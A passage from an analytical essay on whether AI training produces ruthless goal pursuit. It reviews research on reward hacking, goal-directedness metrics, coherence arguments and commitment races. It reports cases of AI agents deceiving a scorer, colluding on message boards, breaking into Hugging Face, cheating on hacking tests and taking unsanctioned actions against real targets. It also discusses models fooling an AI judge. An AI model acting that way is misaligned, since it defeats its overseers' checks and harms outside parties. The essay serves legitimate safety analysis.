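Byrnes could reply that these results don't affect his argument. Jose and Stastny's main training lasted just 24 steps, far too few to make the effects of pretraining irrelevant. How a model justifies moral choices also differs from how it makes them, and a narrow consequentialist might give whatever moral answers people like. The results are evidence against the idea that a little reward for cheating produces general consequentialism, but they provide little evidence about what would happen after much more training.

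The view that learners keep habits tied to particular situations fits several of these findings: the utilitarian model that cooperated in the wrong game, the effect of swapping labels, and the safety training that worked in chats but not elsewhere. It can also explain why Olmo-7B framed its colleague so often but did little else wrong, if that scenario happened to activate what training had strengthened. It explains the effect of permission less well, because the rewarded actions are the same whether or not the model has permission.

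A defender of shard theory could answer that training without permission also strengthens a tendency to do forbidden things, which many situations can activate. That would explain the results, but a tendency that broad is hard to distinguish from a character.

The view that models take on human character fits the effect of permission better than either rival view does. It also better fits the behavior of the moral seller, which kept its prices low, contrary to the formula it was trained on. The model's idea of what kind of agent it is may therefore be what carries over to other settings.

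Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments complicates this. Before the model learned to cheat, they tried to improve its self-image by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helpful because it lets developers find and fix faults in their tests. The model apparently accepted this view. It described cheating favourably, defended that opinion in debate, and rated its own cheating as more acceptable than the original model did. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary cheating runs.

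Jose and Stastny think that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents changed what the model said without breaking this link. The documents may even have strengthened it. So if a self-image is what spreads, it may differ from the one the model describes when asked. A negotiator rewarded for exaggerating could learn that it is a liar, even if it sincerely calls itself honest and its exaggerations harmless. Training on more of these documents might work better, since 200 million tokens (pieces of text) are very few compared with what a model reads in pretraining.

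Cooperation learned in training can also carry over unevenly. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play every role in an organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every agent received credit for the team's result, across 147 training environments. As training went on, the agents reasoned more about one another and offered more help. But in separate tests of collective action, cooperation didn't improve uniformly, and it depended on the incentives and on whether anyone enforced the rules.

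The agents also continued to refuse harmful acts almost without exception. At least 99 percent of those playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report at every stage of training. But in two of the three scenarios, an attempted takeover and a cyberattack, the agents became less likely to tell humans what was going on. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this is because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. The decline could come from a habit fading when nothing rewards it, or from a character that is loyal to its team. In either case, training agents to help their partners didn't make them more open with people outside the team, who in a negotiation would include the other side.

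## Whether trained systems pursue their goals by any available means

An agent with a goal keeps going when something blocks its usual route, and may turn to means that nobody taught it. In the debate over the research AI, Gillen described consequentialist behaviour similarly, as staying on track towards a result when new obstacles appear. But an agent can work hard at a goal and still rule out some means. A determined negotiator might spend a week studying the other side's accounts without considering blackmail. Experiments have mostly measured how hard and consistently AI systems work. Most evidence about which means they will use comes from incidents and tests in 2026.

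### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), takes four steps:

1. Choose a goal the system might have, such as getting cheese.
2. Build models of how agents with that goal would act, at every level of skill. Each model is as random as its level of success allows, so it assumes nothing about the agent except the goal.
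3. Find the model that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Work out how much better this model predicts than random guessing.

For a single choice among *n* actions, the formula is

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[log π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*)] + log *n*

Here *s* is what the agent observes, *a* is what it does, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. The model π<sub>β</sub> gives each action a probability proportional to e<sup>βU</sup>, where U is how much the action is expected to advance the supposed goal. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more often.

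Suppose cheese appears to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability this model gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Adding log 2, which is 0.69, gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

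The score depends heavily on the situations in which one observes the agent. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always turns right also scores 0.69. Once the cheese appears on both sides, the same mouse finds it half the time and scores 0. A high score in familiar conditions therefore doesn't rule out the problem seen in the CoinRun agents.

The score also depends on which outcomes one counts. Any agent that acts predictably gets the top score for the "goal" of taking the actions it takes, which is the trivial kind of consequentialism that Kokotajlo set aside. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring outcomes that don't include the agent's own actions. For a negotiator, one would count its profits or signed contracts but not the wording of its emails.

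Agents score low on this measure when their goals are easy to reach. In a small grid world, even perfect agents scored lower when the researchers enlarged the goal area, because many agents would have reached it by accident. Similarly, a negotiator's deals with desperate buyers are little evidence that it is trying to close deals. The score also doesn't depend on the means an agent uses, so a seller that profits from honesty can score as high as one that profits from blackmail.

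### Whether models use the abilities they have

A weak agent may try its best and fail, while a strong one may succeed without much effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much of its own ability a model uses towards a goal it has been given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

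Their tasks involved stacking blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using height measurements that were off by about 10 percent. It could measure each block any number of times. The researchers first tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only task. From this they calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, careful measuring would give 17.4 cm, and the model's towers reach 16.2 cm. Its score is then (16.2 − 15) / (17.4 − 15), or 0.5.

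All the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed far below its ability.

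These models weren't pursuing the given goal by every available means, since they didn't fully use even the permitted ones. They may have been balancing that goal against something else they had learned, such as keeping answers short. But Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, and developers have since trained models to work for much longer. The agents that OpenAI tested in July 2026 kept trying for days.

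### Consistent errors and random errors

An agent that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask how more capable systems will fail. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. *Variance* is how widely its results scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, which is the share of the error that is random.

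| Offers in repeated runs | Bias² | Variance | Random share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 in half the runs, 5 in the others | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 in half the runs, 7 in the others | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes.

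The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of its errors. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain this pattern. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short answers to the same question, the random share of errors was clearly larger for the long answers, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of size on the share of errors that were random depended on the task. On easy questions this share fell as the models grew, while on the hardest questions it tended to rise, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means that their ability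 to identify the goal improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently.

Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. If bias² and variance are both 1, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.25 and the random share of the error from 50 to 20 percent. But a negotiator can't use averaging to correct a threat it has already sent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems working on hard tasks will probably fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that capability alone makes a system consistent. It bears less on Byrnes's main worry, because the tasks had clear right answers and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They also worry that consistent error will come to dominate where training rewards the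 wrong thing, as when it penalises only the lies an auditor finds.

A mostly random error can also consist of purposeful acts. Suppose the right conduct is never to blackmail anyone, and an agent does so in a share *p* of its runs. If we count each run as 1 or 0, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the random share of the error is 1 − *p*. If the agent blackmails someone in 10 percent of runs, its error is 90 percent random, even if it planned each threat for days. The measure captures how predictable the misconduct is from one run to the next, so any score is compatible with well-organised behaviour within a single run.

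### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must retrieve a secret string from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

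OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents that looked for ways to communicate usually had a task with no honest solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents soon worked out what the secret strings must be, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they spent days trying to deceive it. The scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the strings.

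This effort led to the break-in. The agents hoped that records held by Hugging Face would help them understand the scorer, and METR found that this seemed to be their main motive. Stealing answers mattered less to them, because many were already confident that their task had no proper answer.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. They reasoned that research into cheating would help everyone on the board, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious in reasoning that a reader quotes in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

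If we treat joining the attack as an error, a 90 percent rate of joining means that only 10 percent of the error is random. But the agents were reading one another's messages, so one persuasive message may have swayed many of them, and we can't count them as 533 independent cases. Hägele and colleagues tested models in separate runs, so their results don't cover errors that spread from agent to agent.

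METR's investigators didn't study how training produced this conduct. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

### Deals and promises among the agents

The agents had to manage their dealings with one another, and they developed rules for this within days. An agent could place a "hold" on shared work or veto another agent's plan. One agent continued to respect a hold even though it noticed many others were ignoring it.

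Another team had put one agent in charge of a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent didn't respond, a teammate hesitated to replace it. The teammate looked up how long somebody had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and acted only when nobody objected. The first agent later thanked the teammate. Other agents followed the rules less sincerely. One announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead.

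Agents also made a few trades. In one, an agent offered to keep a process running for another if the other did the same for it, so that a crash on one side wouldn't stop the work. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which let others check who had approved a plan. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

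Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would produce useful information for the other agents. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they risked little by volunteering. Other agents set up scripts to send information to the board after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help them, and one described this as altruistic.

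The agent that had proposed these scripts eventually withdrew its own, more ambitious version. It estimated that the risk to its task was over 10 percent, perhaps over 20, and that the experiment would matter in less than 5 percent of cases. The agent seems to have decided by comparing expected results. A narrow consequentialist could also help its peers, if it valued their success. It is harder to explain why a narrow consequentialist would respect a hold that others are breaking, although the agent may have cared about its reputation.

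These agents seem to have combined calculation with something like norms, but the norms mainly protected other agents on the board. The agents were careful with one another's files while breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Members of a cartel behave similarly. An AI negotiator may likewise keep every promise to its partners and still treat outsiders ruthlessly.

### Tests with an unassigned route

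The UK AI Security Institute has tested five models on hacking tasks with stated rules and an intended path to the solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*, all five sometimes took shortcuts or did things the rules explicitly prohibited.

In another evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case that Simon Willison described on his blog, an agent tried to get harmful material into someone else's software project, while a second agent pretended to have reviewed it.

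The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't cover how they could use the open internet.

The table gives the rates for both evaluations.

| Test | Model | Runs with the conduct | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on hacking tasks | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 85.9% |
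| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 87.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| Unsanctioned action on the live internet | Several models together | 8.2% | 91.8% |

Most runs in both evaluations showed no such conduct. The two differ too much for us to compare the rates between them.

On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach their victims through software they rely on.

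Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors in the institute's simulation, but it misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in another simulation, described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. There, Astra received 34 serious flags for misconduct over 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600, while Sol received 73. Judging by the flagged cases, the tasks were mostly ordinary software and office work.

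### Pursuit of a goal, habit or imitation

One explanation is that these agents pursued their goals by any means they could find. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute attributed the behaviour in its tests to an agent that persistently pursued its assigned objective. The July agents also fit this description, since they tried one route after another. A leading coordinator apparently gave up on Hugging Face when it found nothing there that would help, although its run ended soon afterwards.

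Gillen expected a capable research AI to try methods such as breaking into computers after ordinary ones had failed, and many of these agents did. But MacDermott could reply that breaking into computers is an ordinary method for an agent working on hacking tasks. If an agent whose training had nothing to do with hacking did the same, that would be much stronger evidence against MacDermott's view.

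Training may instead have left the agents with a habit of seeking reward. Their preoccupation with the scorer suggests this, especially since their written plans to tamper with records aimed to deceive an automatic scorer rather than people. They also did little to disguise their written reasoning, though a scorer with the full record could have read it. METR suggests that they may have learned in training not to disguise it, because OpenAI tries not to train on what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in training in May.

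Helping other agents to pass is harder to explain as a habit of seeking one's own reward. But a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, so helping a peer may have earned reward too. A reward-seeking habit could also work together with planning, since the habit might make an agent care about the scorer, and the agent could then search for new ways to satisfy it.

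The remaining explanation is that the agents imitated hackers because the tasks put them in that role. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Under the persona selection model, a decent character may attack computers in an exercise, just as an honest one may bluff at poker. It may also mistake the open internet for part of the exercise. This could help explain why Astra behaved worse in the institute's simulation than elsewhere, if the simulation cast it as a hacker. It explains the July incident less well, because those agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds. They might still have been playing criminals, or competitors who would do anything for points.

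Repeating the tests with one change at a time would help to separate these explanations.

| Change to the test | Goal pursued by all means | Habit of seeking reward | Imitation of a hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same obstacle comes up in bookkeeping or sales | The misconduct continues | It continues if the task seems to have a scorer | It mostly disappears |
| The task matters, but nothing suggests that anyone will score it | It continues | It becomes rarer | It continues |
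| The forbidden route plainly can't help | It stops | It may continue for a while | It may continue |
| The instructions state exactly what is out of bounds | It continues unless the agent expects someone to notice | It changes little unless training penalised such violations | It becomes rarer if the character is a professional tester |

Astra's results are only weak evidence about the first change, because office tasks may seldom leave an agent stuck. As for the last change, the models broke clear rules in about one in ten runs of the cheating tests. Vague instructions therefore can't be the whole explanation, although they may have contributed to the attacks on the live internet.

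The training history would also help test the habit explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether it appeared suddenly. The habit explanation would gain a lot of support if the misconduct grew steadily in tasks where cheating earned reward, but would lose most of its support if copies that never trained on such tasks behaved the same way.

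Without such comparisons, a reader can interpret almost any striking transcript as scheming. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that the evidence for deliberate scheming is still limited and often anecdotal. It adds that good behaviour is also weak evidence of good aims, because a system with bad aims may behave well when doing so serves them.

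The many runs without misconduct are also hard to interpret, because an agent that can succeed honestly has little reason to cheat. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 10 percent of its runs, and only when it has run out of permitted options. If it runs out in 11 percent of its runs, it breaks the rules nearly every time that happens, but if it runs out in every run, it breaks them only one time in ten. The July figures have a similar gap because METR studied only the agents that used the message board, so we don't know how many of the others solved their task, gave up or cheated alone.

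A test of a negotiating AI that knows about the other side's hidden debt would have the same problem. Researchers would need to record when the other side had rejected every reasonable offer, and compare how often the AI made threats before and after that point.

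## Whether reflection, further learning and competition favour consequentialism

Tests of existing systems show how they behave now, but a more capable system may reflect on its own habits, keep learning for years, and face rivals that exploit its weaknesses. People who expect AI to become consequentialist often argue that one of these pressures will gradually remove any scruples it learned in training.

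### Paying three pence for one's own apple

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and pays a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has an apple again and is 3 pence poorer, and a trader can repeat this until the agent's money runs out. A series of trades like this is called a *money pump*.

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised from such cases, and many writers on AI safety have repeated his argument. They argue that an agent risks an avoidable loss of this kind unless we can describe it as maximising expected utility, and that a capable agent that reflects on its preferences will notice the fault and repair it. They conclude that capable agents will come to maximise expected utility.

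The argument draws on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Between any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
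| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that may yield X to the same gamble with Y in X's place |
| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y and risk Z for a good enough chance of X, but not for a very poor one |

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows agents must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Other results do concern sure losses, but some of them apply only to an agent's beliefs about probabilities, and another assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments remain, but they aren't theorems, and they depend on assumptions about how the agent will act.

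Thornley focuses on completeness. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete.

Someone could try to exploit this gap in the agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But it didn't have to make both swaps to follow its preferences, and it can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, it keeps the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. If the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards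 from the last one, the policy protects it from every money pump that exploits incompleteness, and it never has to act against a preference.

The policy also makes the agent's choice depend on the past. If the agent had come across the egg and the album with no history behind them, it could have taken either. So it avoids exploitation partly by giving weight to how its present options came about, which a narrow consequentialist doesn't do.

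One critic replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too strictly. The critic would count any result showing that agents which avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour are consistent in some respect. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) later offered an example of such a result for a simple world without chance, in which agents care only about the state of the world at a final time. That setting leaves out the agents most relevant to bargaining, such as a promise-keeper who cares how the final state came about.

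In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues more modestly that these arguments imply a pressure towards consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The philosopher Adam Bales also accepts that such pressure may exist, but doubts that it is strong enough to make advanced AI fully consistent. A money pump does harm only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Removing every inconsistency would also take effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets.

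Bales points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those in the fruit trades even if every member's preferences are consistent. Many boards still vote this way despite fierce competition between companies. He adds that most real exploitation relies on false information, economic power or threats. Consistent preferences don't protect an agent from any of these, and a consistent narrow consequentialist may still pay a blackmailer.

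### What consistency would require of rules and habits

Even if the money-pump argument worked, a promise-keeper wouldn't have to become a narrow consequentialist. The four conditions require an agent's preferences to fit together, but don't restrict what those preferences are about. The agent that values its ten coins at 10 and keeping its word at 12 can meet all four. It gives the coins away because it prefers keeping its word, so a trader can't use the promise to pump money out of it.

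Bales points out that even the fruit trader maximises expected utility if it values a banana at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Maximising expected utility is then as trivial as being a consequentialist in the sense that Kokotajlo set aside. So we can't predict anything about an AI's behaviour without knowing what it values, which the four conditions don't specify.

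An absolute rule is harder to reconcile with continuity. Suppose a negotiator prefers a large honest profit to a small honest one, and prefers either to telling a lie. Continuity requires it to give up the small profit for a chance at the large one if the risk of ending up lying is small enough. A negotiator with an absolute rule against lying refuses, however small the risk.

Continuity is also the condition for which Bales finds no money pump. The nearest argument shows that an agent that violates continuity would pay a fixed price, say a penny, to escape an arbitrarily small risk. This may be extravagant, but the agent gets something it wants in return. Avoiding every such risk could still hurt the agent in practice, because nearly every message has some chance of misleading somebody. A negotiator that reflected on this would probably either give honesty a very large but finite weight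 or apply its absolute rule only to statements it knows to be false. Either change would still stop it from inventing a rival bid.

Reflection puts more pressure on habits that depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a negotiator would pay 60 for an early delivery slot if the seller calls it "priority", but would sell the same slot for 50 if the buyer calls it "surplus". A partner could sell it the slot, buy it back and gain 10 each time. The small language model whose choices changed when researchers swapped the labels of its actions had a similar fault. We should expect capable systems to lose such habits, especially in situations they meet often. But the negotiator can fix this habit by settling on any single price, which doesn't make it more willing to lie or threaten.

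The other effects of reflection depend on the values the system already has. A rule-following AI might obey grudgingly and look for loopholes, but it could also care about honesty and use its intelligence to be honest in more situations. Gillen worries about AIs that correct their own habits. Such an AI might notice that never bluffing loses it deals, but if it cared about honesty, it might decide that those deals weren't worth having. A participant in the debate objected that developers who keep rewarding results also keep rewarding ways around the rule, so later training could change what the AI cares about.

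### Centuries in a sealed box

Steven Byrnes thinks enough further learning would favour consequentialism. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world. After the equivalent of thousands of years, someone opens the box to see whether the models have developed new sciences and technologies, as people have since 30,000 BC.

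Byrnes believes that language models as we know them could never do this. But suppose some modified version could. He argues that its learning would have to go roughly as follows:

1. The models invent new ideas, then build further ideas on those.
2. Soon there is too much new knowledge to work with from notes. The models have to change their own connections to absorb it.
3. Something must select which ideas to absorb. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, they will also absorb mistakes, build on those and drift into nonsense.
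4. The selection therefore needs a standard of success that doesn't just repeat the models' opinions, such as whether a plan achieves its objective.
5. Century after century, learning by this standard accounts for more of what the models are, and the influence of pretraining fades away.

A reader questioned the second step, suggesting that clever people who could remember only the last hour might still invent a great deal if they took obsessive notes. Byrnes replied with the example of linear algebra, which has dozens of interlocking concepts. He thinks a newcomer needs much longer than an hour to get used to them, however good the notes are, so a series of people with an hour each would never add anything new.

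To see how the fading in the fifth step might work, suppose each round of learning replaces 5 percent of the influences that shape a model's behaviour. After 60 rounds, less than 5 percent of the influences from pretraining are left. Byrnes expects a system formed almost entirely by an objective to pursue that objective ruthlessly.

The calculation assumes that new learning replaces old habits indiscriminately. But reward changes a habit mainly where the habit affects the reward, which is why a habit of refusing low offers can survive when low offers are rare. If the models in the box learn by checking whether proofs are correct, a habit of keeping promises may not reduce their reward. However, they would also have to share out computing power and decide whose projects go ahead, and lying might help a model do better in those decisions. So the argument is more convincing if the models in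 the box compete for resources than if they only prove theorems.

### Keeping character in the training

One reader thought it more than 50 percent likely that future systems could keep learning and remain decent, and proposed that developers keep training the models' character throughout. In the example above, if a tenth of the material in every round trained character, this training's share of the influence would approach 10 percent rather than zero.

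Byrnes doubts that character training would keep working. When a model writes that it will be honest, honest text is likely to follow because people mostly use the word that way. If people always lied after saying they would be honest, training a model to say it would be honest would teach it to lie. The further a model moves from its pretraining, the less reason there is to expect its words about character to connect to its conduct in the same way.

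Developers could instead have a fixed AI judge check the models' behaviour. Byrnes thinks this would fail too, because models trained hard to win the judge's approval will find ways to fool it, and with gentler training they will eventually drift too far to be corrected.

This is a serious problem for a box that nobody opens for thousands of years. Developers who can look inside can replace the judge, test whether the models still keep promises, and stop if they don't. The models may also have their own reasons to preserve the meaning of "honest" if they rely on one another's reports to make discoveries. But needing honest reports from one another wouldn't necessarily make them honest with outsiders, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

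The same reader argued that what people learn depends on their values as well as on success at a task. They choose subgoals that fit their values, and often notice when success at a subgoal conflicts with those values. An AI negotiator might set out to renew more contracts and discover that hiding a price rise works well. If it already cares about honesty, it can discard that lesson and keep the rest of what it learned.

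The check would slow the drift towards ruthlessness, but it has the same weakness as the planner that values honesty. When a misleading letter passes as honest, success doesn't correct the mistake. Over many rounds, the negotiator may learn from each such letter to accept a slightly worse one.

Another reader wondered whether the social instincts that models pick up by imitation could guide their later learning, as human instincts guide human learning. The reader thought this possible, but expected developers to make the models ruthless by accident unless the developers knew exactly what they were doing or were extremely lucky.

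### When bullying pays, and when resistance pays

Daniel Kokotajlo expects competition to work against ruthlessness. In the discussion of his post on commitment races, he called consequentialism "a repulsor state, not an attractor state", meaning a condition that agents tend to move away from. As in the ultimatum game, an aggressive demand stops being worthwhile once enough responders refuse it, and fewer need to refuse if each refusal starts a fight.

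Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide, and one of them can demand either 8 or 5. Everybody accepts a demand for 5. When the demand is for 8, *yielders* accept the remaining 2, while *resisters* refuse, and the fight that follows costs each side 5. If a share *r* of responders are resisters and the demander can't tell which, a demand for 8 earns on average

8 × (1 − *r*) − 5 × *r* = 8 − 13*r*

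A fair demand always earns 5, so bullying earns more only if *r*, the share of resisters, is below 3/13, or about 23 percent. Bullying earns 6.7 with 10 percent resisters and only 2.8 with 40 percent. Kokotajlo adds that bullies may do even worse, because others might join forces against them in advance.

A demander that turns fair because this calculation favours fairness is still a narrow consequentialist. Responders face the pressure to become something else, because a narrow consequentialist that already faces a demand for 8 will take the 2 units. Whether a responder gains from becoming a resister before it faces a demand depends on the demanders it will meet.

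Some of them, as another participant in the discussion objected, may already have committed themselves and won't adapt. Suppose a share *c* of demanders have committed themselves to 8, while the rest learn a responder's rule before they make a demand. A yielder gets 2 from all of them. A resister gets 5 from those who adapt and loses 5 to those who have committed, which comes to

5 × (1 − *c*) − 5 × *c* = 5 − 10*c*

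This is more than 2 only if *c* is below 30 percent. If some demanders ask everyone for 5, yielders earn more than 2, so the limit on *c* is even lower.

So competition can push either way. Where many responders resist, early commitments to 8 lose money and should become rarer, which makes resistance safer. Where many demanders have already committed, resisting loses money and should die out, which makes further commitments more profitable. Kokotajlo's claim depends on how many agents resist and how many have committed at the start. He expects realistic agents to begin with defences from evolution, culture or training, which would favour the better outcome, in which commitments become rarer. An AI also helps if resisting is part of its character, because it goes on resisting even when giving in would earn it more.

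The participant who raised the objection agreed that commitments to unconditional aggression are probably rare, since only an agent with unusual values and little to lose would make them. But nobody knows whether misaligned AIs will have such values.

A system that can rewrite its own values might respond to these incentives through reflection alone. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an advanced AI could have reason to change its utility function to cooperate, bargain and make promises more effectively. This works only if others can observe at least part of the function. In the example above, an AI could add a strong dislike of unfair splits, so that it really prefers to refuse them. Miller and colleagues think fierce competition might even lead different AIs to nearly the same utility function.

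However, Miller and colleagues include threats and blackmail among the abilities that such a change could improve. An AI might give itself a love of revenge as readily as a love of fairness. Either would make it less narrowly consequentialist if it gave weight to what others had done, but only the love of fairness would make the AI safer to deal with.

### Why agents commit before they know enough

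These incentives produce a commitment race. A demander wants to commit before responders become resisters, and responders want to become resisters before they learn that a demander has committed. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before they find out that their demands are incompatible.

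Suppose the resource is worth 10 units. If neither AI commits, they take 5 each. If only one commits, it gets 6 and the other settles for 4. If both commit, they fight and each loses 5. Let *q* be the chance that the second AI has already committed or will commit before it learns of the first AI's commitment. For the first AI, committing yields 6 × (1 − *q*) − 5 × *q* on average, while waiting yields 5 × (1 − *q*) + 4 × *q*. Committing is better only if *q* is below 10 percent.

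That should make a careful agent hesitate. One commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* argued that an agent able to bind itself irrevocably would be far more reluctant to do so than people are to swear oaths, because it would give up the chance to use what it learns later. The danger is that each AI, early on, believes the other has hardly begun thinking about the matter. If two similar AIs reason this way at the same stage, both will wrongly put *q* below 10 percent.

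Kokotajlo agreed that an agent has to balance the disadvantage of ignorance against the benefit of committing early. All agents would do better if they all waited and learned more, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. He also rejected the commenter's suggestion that the agent with more knowledge will win. If an ignorant agent commits to a plan that benefits itself, a better-informed narrow consequentialist that finds out will go along with the plan.

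*The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons why the fact that such disasters are rare among people is only somewhat reassuring. Victims may find it harder to retaliate against an AI than against a human bully. An AI may also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents that would exploit weakness. And people do make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, especially where no government can stop them.

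General intelligence may not be enough to avoid the problem. An AI could become very good at solving problems alone, and even at cooperating with a team, without practising situations where learning about an opponent weakens its own position. Kokotajlo suggests that such an AI could first commit itself to something modest, then keep learning about the world and bargaining, but put off thinking about what particular opponents might have committed to until it had found a good way to respond. This helps only if the AI sees the danger before it learns too much, and if others don't use the delay to commit themselves.

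### Making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever bargaining strategies they use. DiGiovanni describes two main ways to achieve one.

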